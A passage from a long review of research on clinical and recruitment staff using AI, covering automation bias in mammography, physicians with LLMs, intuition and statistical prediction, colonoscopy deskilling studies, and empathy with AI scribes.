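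Eye tracking showed that when reading the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. These may be part of the cause, but a 6% fall in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may have looked at a cancer and decided that it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

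Taib and colleagues recommend adjusting the AI to miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. But readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none, so an AI that marks everything faintly suspicious would slow them down. In time they might also start ignoring the marks.

Not every eye-tracking study found a loss. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists were better overall at ranking women with cancer above those without. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time showed no clear change, according to RSNA. The two studies are compatible because an AI can help on most cases and do harm on the ones it misses, and Taib and colleagues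 chose their cases to include many that the AI missed.

### From the experiment to the clinic

As in Skitka's flight simulations, the net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. Lunit's system missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the NHS readers' test set, or 35%. If readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on those cancers, it has to rise by about 17 points on the others to offset the loss. If the AI missed only one cancer in ten, a rise of less than 4 points would be enough. In the Swedish screening trial MASAI, AI support increased the number of cancers found, so a good system can have a net benefit even if readers rely on it too much when it raises no alert.

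People tend to check less when they expect few errors, so we can't just multiply the 32 points by a product's real error rate. For the same reason, experiments packed with errors could understate over-reliance. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. The NHS readers had little previous experience with AI, so the study couldn't test this.

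Test sets also change how people read. Two-thirds of the NHS readers' cases were cancers, compared with well under one woman in a hundred in ordinary screening. When reading without AI, they wanted to recall about four in five of the healthy women whom the AI had marked, whereas screening programmes recall only a few in a hundred. These cases were difficult, but the readers were also clearly expecting cancer. That expectation may change how people respond to a mark or to its absence.

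Another problem is that Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI and chose which of its suggestions would be wrong. A real system's mistakes are often on images that people also find hard, so a planted mistake might be easier to spot. It might also be an error that no real product would make. Sánchez seems right to conclude that the two mammography experiments show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong and missing AI prompts, but don't give a realistic estimate of how much accuracy radiologists lose in practice.

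The mammography results don't apply directly to triage. A radiologist can study the same image as the AI for as long as she needs. A triage nurse has only a few minutes, though she can question the patient, and his condition may worsen after he leaves the desk. The results are most relevant where staff see only alerts, such as a list of high-risk patients or a sepsis alarm, because they may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. When the software gives every patient a level, a missed emergency is wrongly shown as level 4, for example, and the nurse can disagree with that recommendation.

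### When the model does better alone

Doctors using LLMs have sometimes had the opposite problem. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) ran a trial with 50 physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each one, and their next steps.

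Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It outscored physicians working without it by an estimated 16 points, but with only six cases the confidence interval is wide (2 to 30 points).

The physicians would probably have done much better if they had handed in what GPT-4 produced on its own. That looks like under-reliance, although the trial didn't record enough to be sure. Some physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions and received poor answers, and others may have stuck with their first diagnosis. Sánchez points out that nobody tested these explanations.

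GPT-4 is now several generations old, and other trials have found that it helped. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) later gave 92 physicians cases on managing patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as the model alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the extra thinking time may explain part of the gain.

Another 2025 trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, included a triage decision about a patient with possible heart trouble. Physicians answered first, then could change their answers after getting help from an AI. Only 12% initially chose the right answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% chose low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose low-dose aspirin and another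 appointment in a week. Both of these groups, 88% of the physicians, chose care that was not urgent enough, although the paper counts only the 26% as under-triaging.

Many of the improvements after AI help were on this question. Some physicians had missed subtle changes on the patient's heart tracing, and some were reassured because the symptoms had gone away. One difficult case isn't enough to estimate how often physicians under-triage, but it shows that an AI can correct a mistake most of them make.

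The strongest challenge to unaided judgement comes from a Harvard-led study published in 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the records of nearly 80 real patients from a Boston emergency department to two experienced physicians and to a model from OpenAI's o1 series, which dates from 2024. Each proposed diagnoses at triage, at the first assessment by a doctor, and at admission. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing their source.

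At triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or something very close for about two-thirds of the patients, and each of the two physicians did so for about half. The model's lead was largest at this intake stage, when there was the least information, and it narrowed as the record grew and all three improved.

These were real records, with the gaps and clutter that made-up cases lack. But the two physicians, like the model, worked only from the records, whereas they would normally meet the patient. Nobody tested a physician who had met the patient and could also use the model. Naming the right diagnosis is also different from setting the right urgency. A nurse can see that a man needs care immediately without knowing whether he has a blood clot in his lung or a heart attack.

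### What a written case leaves out

If a model is more accurate than a doctor, the doctor will rarely improve its answers by reading the same text. The Mount Sinai triage study showed that meeting the patient doesn't guarantee an improvement either.

The nurse has a better chance of catching a mistake when the text itself is wrong or incomplete. At intake she has to ask the questions, decide which answers matter and put them in order, whereas in a written case someone has already done this. A patient may say "a bit of indigestion" because he is embarrassed or afraid, and a model that receives only those words will judge the urgency of indigestion. The nurse can ask where it hurts, watch him try to sit down, or take his pulse again because the first reading looked odd. None of the trials with written cases gave physicians the chance to do this, so they can't show how much difference it makes.

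Some clinics are removing that chance. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* describes interviews with Swedish primary care nurses who had moved from telephone calls to written messages. The nurses said they had lost the "clinical ear", their ability to hear urgency in a caller's tone, breathing or hesitation. In another pilot, patients ticked symptoms on a form that had nothing to do with their complaint, and nurses didn't know what to make of them. On the telephone, the nurses could have asked. A nurse who gets only the form has the same information as the software, and so has much less reason to overrule it.

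## Intuition: when it is worth keeping and whether AI use erodes it

The "clinical ear" that the Swedish nurses missed is a form of intuition, which is fast recognition learned from many past cases. An experienced nurse hears a caller stop for breath mid-sentence and knows something is wrong, often before she can explain why. She is matching the call to others she has taken, without consciously comparing them step by step.

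In 1984, Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows named the knowledge that lets doctors do this "illness scripts". A script covers who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body, and which signs and symptoms follow. A medical student may know the same facts about heart attacks but has to recall them one at a time. A doctor who has seen a hundred heart attacks recognises the next one as a whole and notices when a detail doesn't fit.

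Recruiters have something similar, such as a picture of what a good salesperson is like in an interview. They may trust it as much as the doctor trusts hers, whether or not it is accurate.

### Regular patterns and prompt feedback

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied confident experts who were wrong. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular patterns, so that what the expert can observe is a reasonable guide to what will happen, and she must have had the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that her confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

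Triage meets the first condition fairly well, because illness follows regular patterns. People in shock go pale and clammy, and children with pneumonia breathe fast. Feedback is less consistent. If a nurse sends a patient to the waiting room and he collapses there, she finds out within the hour. But if she rushes a patient with a harmless stomach ache to a doctor, she is busy with someone else when the tests come back, and nobody tells her he could have waited.

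Someone who gets that kind of feedback should become better at avoiding dangerous delays than at avoiding needless urgency. The US triage figures fit this, since staff rated patients too urgent far more often than not urgent enough, although nurses also have good reason to be cautious. A nurse's intuition can also be good on one question and poor on another. She often sees which patients get worse in front of her, but she may never hear which ones went to a ward that evening, which is what the Mount Sinai study asked nurses to predict.

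Hiring meets neither condition well. Even structured interviews predict job performance only moderately well, and interviewers get feedback on new employees months late and never get it on rejected applicants.

What a manager does learn can mislead her if her own actions influenced the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century hospital physician who had a remarkable ability to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease he was predicting. Similarly, a manager who gives her favourite recruits the best training and the easiest customers helps make her own hunches come true.

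James Shanteau's 1992 survey of research on experts found a similar pattern. He listed personnel selectors, stockbrokers and court judges among the professions whose experts had performed poorly, and livestock judges and chess masters among those whose experts had performed well. Nurses and physicians appeared in both groups.

Intuition in hiring can still be useful if interviewers first have to collect the right information. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes an interview he designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait separately. They disliked working so mechanically, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. This score predicted recruits' later performance about as well as the sum of the six ratings, and much better than the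 army's old interviews had.

### The case for formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl took up the narrower question of whether a person or a formula should combine the information once it has been collected. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two at predicting outcomes such as whether students would pass a course or prisoners would break parole. The formula did about as well as the experts, or better, in all but one study.

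Later research mostly agreed with him. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found 136 such studies in medicine, psychology and related fields. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The formulas' advantage was especially large when the experts had interviewed the person.

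Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) looked at hiring and student admissions. When experts combined test scores and ratings in their heads, their judgement had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined the information.

Formulas have an advantage because they are consistent. Lewis Goldberg showed this in "Man versus Model of Man" (1970). He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged, from personality test results, whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he built a simple formula that predicted the psychologist's answers. Most of these formulas diagnosed the patients more accurately than the psychologists they were based on. The psychologists had useful knowledge but applied it inconsistently.

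Meehl did see a place for human judgement. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes every week. If you know that he broke his leg this morning, you should ignore the formula. But Meehl worried that experts would find such exceptions too often. The managers who overrode the hiring test had the same problem, since many of them presumably thought they had spotted an exception.

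Modern AI systems can use thousands of inputs where older formulas used a handful, which strengthens his argument when the inputs are complete. But a formula can only combine what somebody has noticed and recorded. Kahneman and Klein describe research on nurses who cared for premature babies and could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. When researchers took them through past cases in detail, the nurses described signs, some of which weren't in the medical literature. Once those signs are recorded, other nurses can learn them and a model can use them.

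### A feeling about a sick child

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) tested whether a doctor's gut feeling provides information that an ordinary examination misses. In "Clinicians' Gut Feeling about Serious Infections in Children", they analysed the records of 3,890 children and teenagers seen in primary care in Flanders. Doctors recorded their clinical assessment and, separately, whether they felt that something was wrong.

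The doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill. Six of those children later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt uneasy about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six.

| Doctor's feeling about a child who seemed not seriously ill | Children | Serious infections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | 46 | 2 | 1 in 23 |
| No such feeling | 3,323 | 4 | 1 in 831 |

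A child with a serious infection was about 25 times as likely to make the doctor uneasy as a child without one. This estimate is very imprecise because there were only six infections (95% confidence interval 8 to 82), but even the low end is high for a single medical sign. If the doctors had acted on every such feeling, they might have caught two more serious infections, with 44 false alarms. Most parents would accept that many false alarms for an illness such as meningitis, particularly if acting means another examination or a phone call the next morning.

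Doctors were more likely to have the feeling when a child was drowsy or didn't laugh, was breathing abnormally, or had had a convulsion. It was most strongly linked to parents saying that this illness was different from anything they had seen in their child before.

This doesn't refute Meehl, because nobody compared the doctors with a formula that had the same information. A formula that included "parent says this illness is different" might have done as well as the doctors. The two findings are compatible if staff treat a gut feeling as a piece of evidence. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient at level 4 could look again for the cause, or record her concern so the next person or the model can use it.

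The result is also puzzling given Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Only about one in 560 of the children who seemed well had a serious infection, so a family doctor may wait months or years for a single case to learn from. Perhaps the doctors learned to recognise very sick children during their training on hospital wards, where there were many more of them. If so, their intuition depended on plenty of earlier practice, and it matters whether the next generation of doctors will get the same.

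### How a skill could fade

Over-reliance can be seen while radiologists are using the software, but they have to be tested without it to see whether they have also lost any ability. None of the mammography experiments in the last section tested readers without AI after a long period of using it, so they don't show whether AI use erodes ability.

Regular use of AI could damage a nurse's ability to triage alone in several ways. A nurse who triaged well for ten years may get worse through lack of unaided practice, which is deskilling. One who has had the software since her first day may never become good at triage, which researchers call never-skilling. A nurse might also pick up the system's errors, which is mis-skilling. For example, if the software regularly rates older people's falls as less urgent than they are, she may start to see those falls as routine after a few thousand of its recommendations.

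The simplest reason to expect deskilling is that people who use AI get less practice doing the task themselves. Airline pilots are a much-studied case. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display, and triage nurses also rely mainly on mental skills.

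Staff who use AI can lose feedback on their own judgement even if they keep practising. If a nurse sees the software's "level 3" before making her own guess, and the patient turns out to have needed level 3, she learns that the software was right but not whether she would have been. Kahneman and Klein's second condition implies that her intuition then stops improving, however many patients she sees.

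AI may also change where people look. In a letter to a medical journal, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov describe an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which doctors watched the lining of the bowel for polyps. When AI marked suspicious spots, the doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance, and they more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that doctors wait for the marks when they should be searching. They may be right, but the experiment measured eye movements with the AI on, so the same doctors might still search carefully without it.

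There is some direct evidence of mis-skilling. In "Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases" (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had volunteers classify images of made-up tissue samples with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type of image. After the researchers took the AI away, the volunteers still made its mistake more often than people who had never had its help. They weren't doctors and had no earlier experience that might have protected them, so the experiment models a trainee better than a consultant.

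### Three colonoscopy studies

The best evidence on whether experienced professionals lose skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. The AI analyses the video and marks possible polyps on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the procedure. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

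Three research groups have followed doctors who used AI in colonoscopy and measured how well they performed without it: Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*; Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*; and Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*.

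| | Poland (Budzyń) | Norway (Pedersen) | Japan (Okumura) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | 53, no beginners |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third with AI | 4,712, half with AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | Before it arrived, then on alternating dates while they were using it | Before it arrived, then after its removal | Throughout, in rooms that didn't have it |
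| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate | An adenoma of any size |
| Change in finds without AI | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% | Rose for doctors with high initial rates, no clear change for the others |

### Poland: a fall of six points

The four Polish centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so for about three months after the centres introduced it, doctors used it for some patients and not for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies done without AI in that period with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. The detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

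The ratio of the odds of finding an adenoma in the two periods was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), after allowing for patients' age and sex. A ratio of 1 would mean no change.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Four months after publication, in reply to letters about the study, they described it as work that generates a hypothesis. The more cautious description is better because much else changed at the centres at the same time.

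On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 (734 of them with AI). These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from those over 60, and they didn't know how long doctors spent looking or why 37% of patients had come.

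The colonoscopies done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% before AI was introduced, though this difference could be chance. In randomised trials, this kind of AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. If the doctors had become worse only at working alone, we would expect the rate with AI to be higher than before. Both rates could have fallen because the patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had started to search less carefully both with and without AI. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

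Whatever the cause, the fall was very uneven. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is well within the range of chance. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall. AI seems unlikely to damage women's skills in particular. Rates fell most for the doctors and centres that started with the highest ones, as they would if some of those high rates had been luck. The confidence intervals also take little account of how much the change varied among the 19 doctors, so they probably make the result look more certain than it is.

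The additional adenomas that doctors missed seem to have been mainly the less dangerous ones. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062), and they found eight cancers, compared with six before.

Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. To rule out other trends over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise a polyp. They may have got used to waiting for the mark on the screen, a habit that is perhaps easier to drop than a lost skill is to relearn.

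Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable reading in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They suggest that doctors who leave the spotting to the AI can give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to the arrival of calculators. They say the Polish study shows it happening, but the study didn't measure whether doctors got better at anything else. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that hospitals would still have to keep up doctors' unaided skills, for example with scheduled practice without AI.

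### Norway: no clear change

In a Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, each doctor did a series of colonoscopies without AI, then one with it, then one after its removal. The less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, found more polyps while they had the AI, but the experienced doctors did not. After the AI was removed, neither group's polyp detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate, although the researchers had expected the benefit to last.

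For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). From a starting point of 28.3%, that interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The odds ratio also isn't adjusted for changes in the patients, but these were small. The last series included fewer patients having check-ups after earlier polyps, which could explain about half of the one-point fall.

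The two studies' intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, although people often describe the studies as contradicting each other. A rough test of the difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is at most suggestive of a real difference. A modest loss of skill in both countries would fit both results quite well.

Both studies could also be right, because they counted different things. The Polish doctors seem to have missed mostly smaller or less advanced adenomas. The Norwegian count excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would show only part of a similar drop in detection. It also includes polyps that weren't adenomas and relies on the doctor's own estimate of size. Pedersen and colleagues chose this measure because the national register already records it, and they acknowledge that it is less well tested than the adenoma rate.

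The Polish doctors also still had AI on other days, so a habit of waiting for it could carry over, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew they wouldn't have it for the next patient. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after people stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital that uses AI every day and has occasional outages.

The Norwegian figures for less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last series, so the doctors who found more polyps had more weight in the later rate. After allowing for which doctors did the colonoscopies, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). An average of 17 months passed between the first and last series, and we might expect doctors at this stage to improve in that time. The AI could have held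 back some of that improvement, or the doctors may have had little left to gain, since other research has found that trainees' detection levels off after about 300 colonoscopies.

### Japan: three years of use

Neither of those studies would detect a loss that takes years to develop. The Japanese study ran from 2021 to 2023 at one hospital that had AI in half of its rooms. Okumura and colleagues matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running score of how often doctors met a target rate. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the hospital had AI kept improving, even in the rooms without it. The others neither improved nor got worse.

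This is reassuring about large losses of skill, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors could have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide some harm from the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill doctors, but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. It also mistakenly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when every doctor in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

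Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

The Japanese researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for anyone to need help spotting them, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. That explanation is more likely, but if the matching missed a difference that big, the study's other comparisons between the groups are also less trustworthy.

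Sánchez searched for research on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. None of the three groups randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI and then tested them all unaided. Such a trial would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each arm to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 25.4%, and more if doctors differ a lot in how they respond. Budzyń and colleagues have themselves called for randomised trials.

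### Learning a skill with AI

The strongest experiment on never-skilling comes from programming. In "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, a company that sells AI coding tools, gave 52 programmers a task that required a software library new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library.

The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily have been chance.

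The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which gave them the practice and feedback that intuition needs. Among those with AI, people who had it do the whole task tended to score below 40%, while people who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, scored 65% or more. The researchers didn't assign anyone to these ways of working, and there were only a few people in each, so the better learners may have been the more curious programmers. But the pattern matches Padmakumar and colleagues' finding that some programmers relied heavily on AI and still understood their code very well.

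This evidence applies only loosely to a clinic or a recruitment office. The quiz tested explicit knowledge, not quick recognition built up over years, and because it came straight after the task, it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up in a week. A programmer can also decide what to ask the AI, whereas a triage nurse gets a recommendation for every patient whether she wants one or not. The experiment makes it plausible that a trainee nurse would learn less with the software on, but we can't use it to estimate how much less.

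There is slight evidence that AI can even help beginners learn colonoscopy. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors, some of whom had trained with AI, once they were working independently. Those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality, but with so few doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

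The result is plausible, though. When the AI marks a polyp that the trainee has overlooked, she is corrected within a second and can look at the spot to see what she missed, as she could with an experienced supervisor. The programmers' assistant mostly supplied an answer before they had tried to find one. Showing a triage level before the nurse has spoken to the patient is closer to the programmers' case, while showing it after she has chosen her own level would be closer to the trainee's.

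### What recruiters report

Nobody seems to have tested recruiters' unaided judgement before and after they started using AI. The nearest evidence comes from Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), who interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 for *Resume-ing Control*. All 22 used generative AI at work, for tasks such as summarising CVs and writing interview questions and scoring guides.

Several described losing touch with parts of their work. One said of reading CVs by hand, "I'm not going to read that." Another used ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand. She felt she was only reading from a prompter, and knew she would learn more from proper training. A director of recruitment complained that his team had interviewed candidates with an AI-written scoring guide without anyone noticing that it included an item that shouldn't have been there.

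The most anxious were new to the job. A recruiter with one year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she didn't want to be unable to work if she lost access to it. That sounds like never-skilling, since she had hardly had time to acquire the skills before AI took over the work. Others had learned from ChatGPT, including one who could now write spreadsheet formulas that it used to write for her.

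These accounts show that some recruiters fear deskilling, though Surati and colleagues describe them as evidence of deskilling itself. A recruiter who doesn't want to read CVs may still be able to do it well, and nobody tested whether she could. The interviewers also raised the subject of deskilling themselves. They had contacted 560 people to find most of their 22 participants, so the participants may have stronger feelings about AI than most recruiters.

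Some recruiters in the interviews said they relied on their instincts more than before, which is evidence against the idea that intuition is fading. Applicants now use AI to write CVs that match the job description perfectly, so these recruiters have stopped trusting CVs and rely instead on "vibe checks" and a sense of who will fit the company's culture. Some also saw this as the part of their job that AI couldn't take over. They may be right, but they get too little feedback on these judgements to know whether they make them well.

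## Empathy in intake and selection

A recruiter's "vibe check" depends partly on how she feels about an applicant, and nurses often see empathy as the human part of their job. Empathy covers several abilities, and AI may affect one without affecting the others.

### Understanding, sharing and acting

When a man at the triage desk keeps joking about his chest pain, the nurse may understand that he is frightened, which psychologists call cognitive empathy. She may feel some of his fear herself, which is emotional empathy. She may also want to help him, and so check on him every ten minutes. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, call this wish to help motivational empathy. Others call it compassion or concern.

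People can have one of these without the others. A fraudster may understand his victim's fears very well, and a father who shares his child's panic may be unable to help her.

At intake, empathy mainly affects what the nurse finds out. In two American surveys by Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues (2018), 61% and 81% of people said they had withheld medically relevant information from a clinician, most often because they didn't want to be lectured or judged. A nurse who notices embarrassment can phrase the question so it is easier to answer. But people sometimes tell a machine more. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had volunteers talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was controlling it.

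Empathy has measurable but modest effects on patient outcomes. Jeremy Howick and colleagues (2018) pooled randomised trials in which some clinicians showed more empathy than usual, and found that patients' pain, anxiety and satisfaction improved by about 0.18 standard deviations. Kelly Haskard Zolnierek and Robin DiMatteo (2009) found that patients' odds of following their treatment were 1.62 times as high when their doctors had communication training. Neither result shows which kind of empathy helps. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* links empathic care to greater trust, and a lack of empathy to people avoiding care. However, patients who already trust a doctor may rate her as more empathetic.

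In hiring, empathy can help an interviewer learn what a form leaves out. The form shows a two-year gap in employment, but not that the applicant spent those years looking after his dying mother. An interviewer who senses his unease about the gap can ask about it, and if she cares about treating him fairly, she will ask even when she has six more interviews that day. Nobody seems to have measured how much this kind of listening improves hiring. The poor record of unstructured interviews suggests that many interviewers hear such context without using it well.

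### Whether AI makes staff less empathetic

No study seems to have measured the empathy of nurses, doctors or recruiters before they started using AI and again some time afterwards. The claims that AI erodes empathy and that it frees staff to be more caring are therefore both untested.

The nearest evidence is about AI note-taking tools, or "scribes", which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied a scribe in 14 American emergency departments. Patients gave the top rating for "Doctors took the time to listen" after 82.0% of visits with the scribe and 76.6% of visits without it, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 8.6). Patients whose visits used the scribe weren't clearly more likely to recommend the clinician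 (77.6% against 75.0%).

Kashiouris and colleagues found about the same difference in listening when they compared each clinician's visits with and without the scribe, so the difference doesn't just reflect better listeners adopting the tool. But clinicians decided when to switch it on, and the typical user used it for only 16% of notes. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have avoided it in fragmented, multilingual or sensitive conversations. Patients in those conversations might have felt less listened to anyway. Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent, since it lists 26,583 AI-assisted notes but 42,610 visits with at least one such note.

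Smaller studies have mixed results. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, patient satisfaction didn't change, and a rise in "provider listened to me" scores among the heaviest users could have been due to chance. Doctors are more enthusiastic. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, they said they could face their patients instead of the screen and found it easier to empathise with people who arrived with a long list of complaints. The study included only doctors who had chosen to use the tool, and it did not collect their patients' views.

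A doctor can listen well, but what the patient said may still be lost if an AI scribe drafts the notes. In the Australian trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 58% of the scribe's drafts went into the record unchanged, although some drafts contained mistakes or invented details. If a patient finally mentions that she has stopped taking her tablets, but the draft leaves it out and the doctor doesn't correct it, the next clinician won't see it in the record.

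Scribes take over typing, whereas automated assessments, such as a triage level or a ranking, take over part of the judgement. A nurse with a scribe still has to work out what is wrong with the patient, so she has a reason to listen. She may feel less need to listen if the screen already shows a triage level of 4.

### Vallor's argument about moral skill

In "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor follows Aristotle in arguing that treating people well takes skill as well as good intentions. A kind nurse may still fail to notice that a quiet patient is ashamed, or may notice and say the wrong thing. People acquire this skill through repeated practice in real situations. If machines take over those situations, fewer people will get the practice they need to develop it.

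Vallor's argument is philosophical, and she offers no measurements of anyone's moral skill. The comparison with practical skills makes it plausible, though even the evidence that doctors lose diagnostic skill is uncertain. She also accepts that technology could strengthen moral skill if it gave people more time to practise.

The effect on staff empathy depends on which part of the work the software removes. An AI scribe leaves the conversation in place, but an online form that replaces the intake call removes it, and a filter that rejects applicants automatically means that no recruiter has to consider their circumstances. The argument that software erodes empathy assumes that the old way of working gave staff good practice in it. Recruiters who spent their days rejecting people after 30 seconds with each CV may have been learning to be indifferent to applicants.

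### Rating the replies

In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues published a result that seemed to contradict the view, often held, that empathy is the one thing AI can't do. They took 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on a Reddit forum, had ChatGPT answer the same ones, and asked clinicians to rate the replies without telling them who wrote each one. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that the raters considered 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of evaluations.

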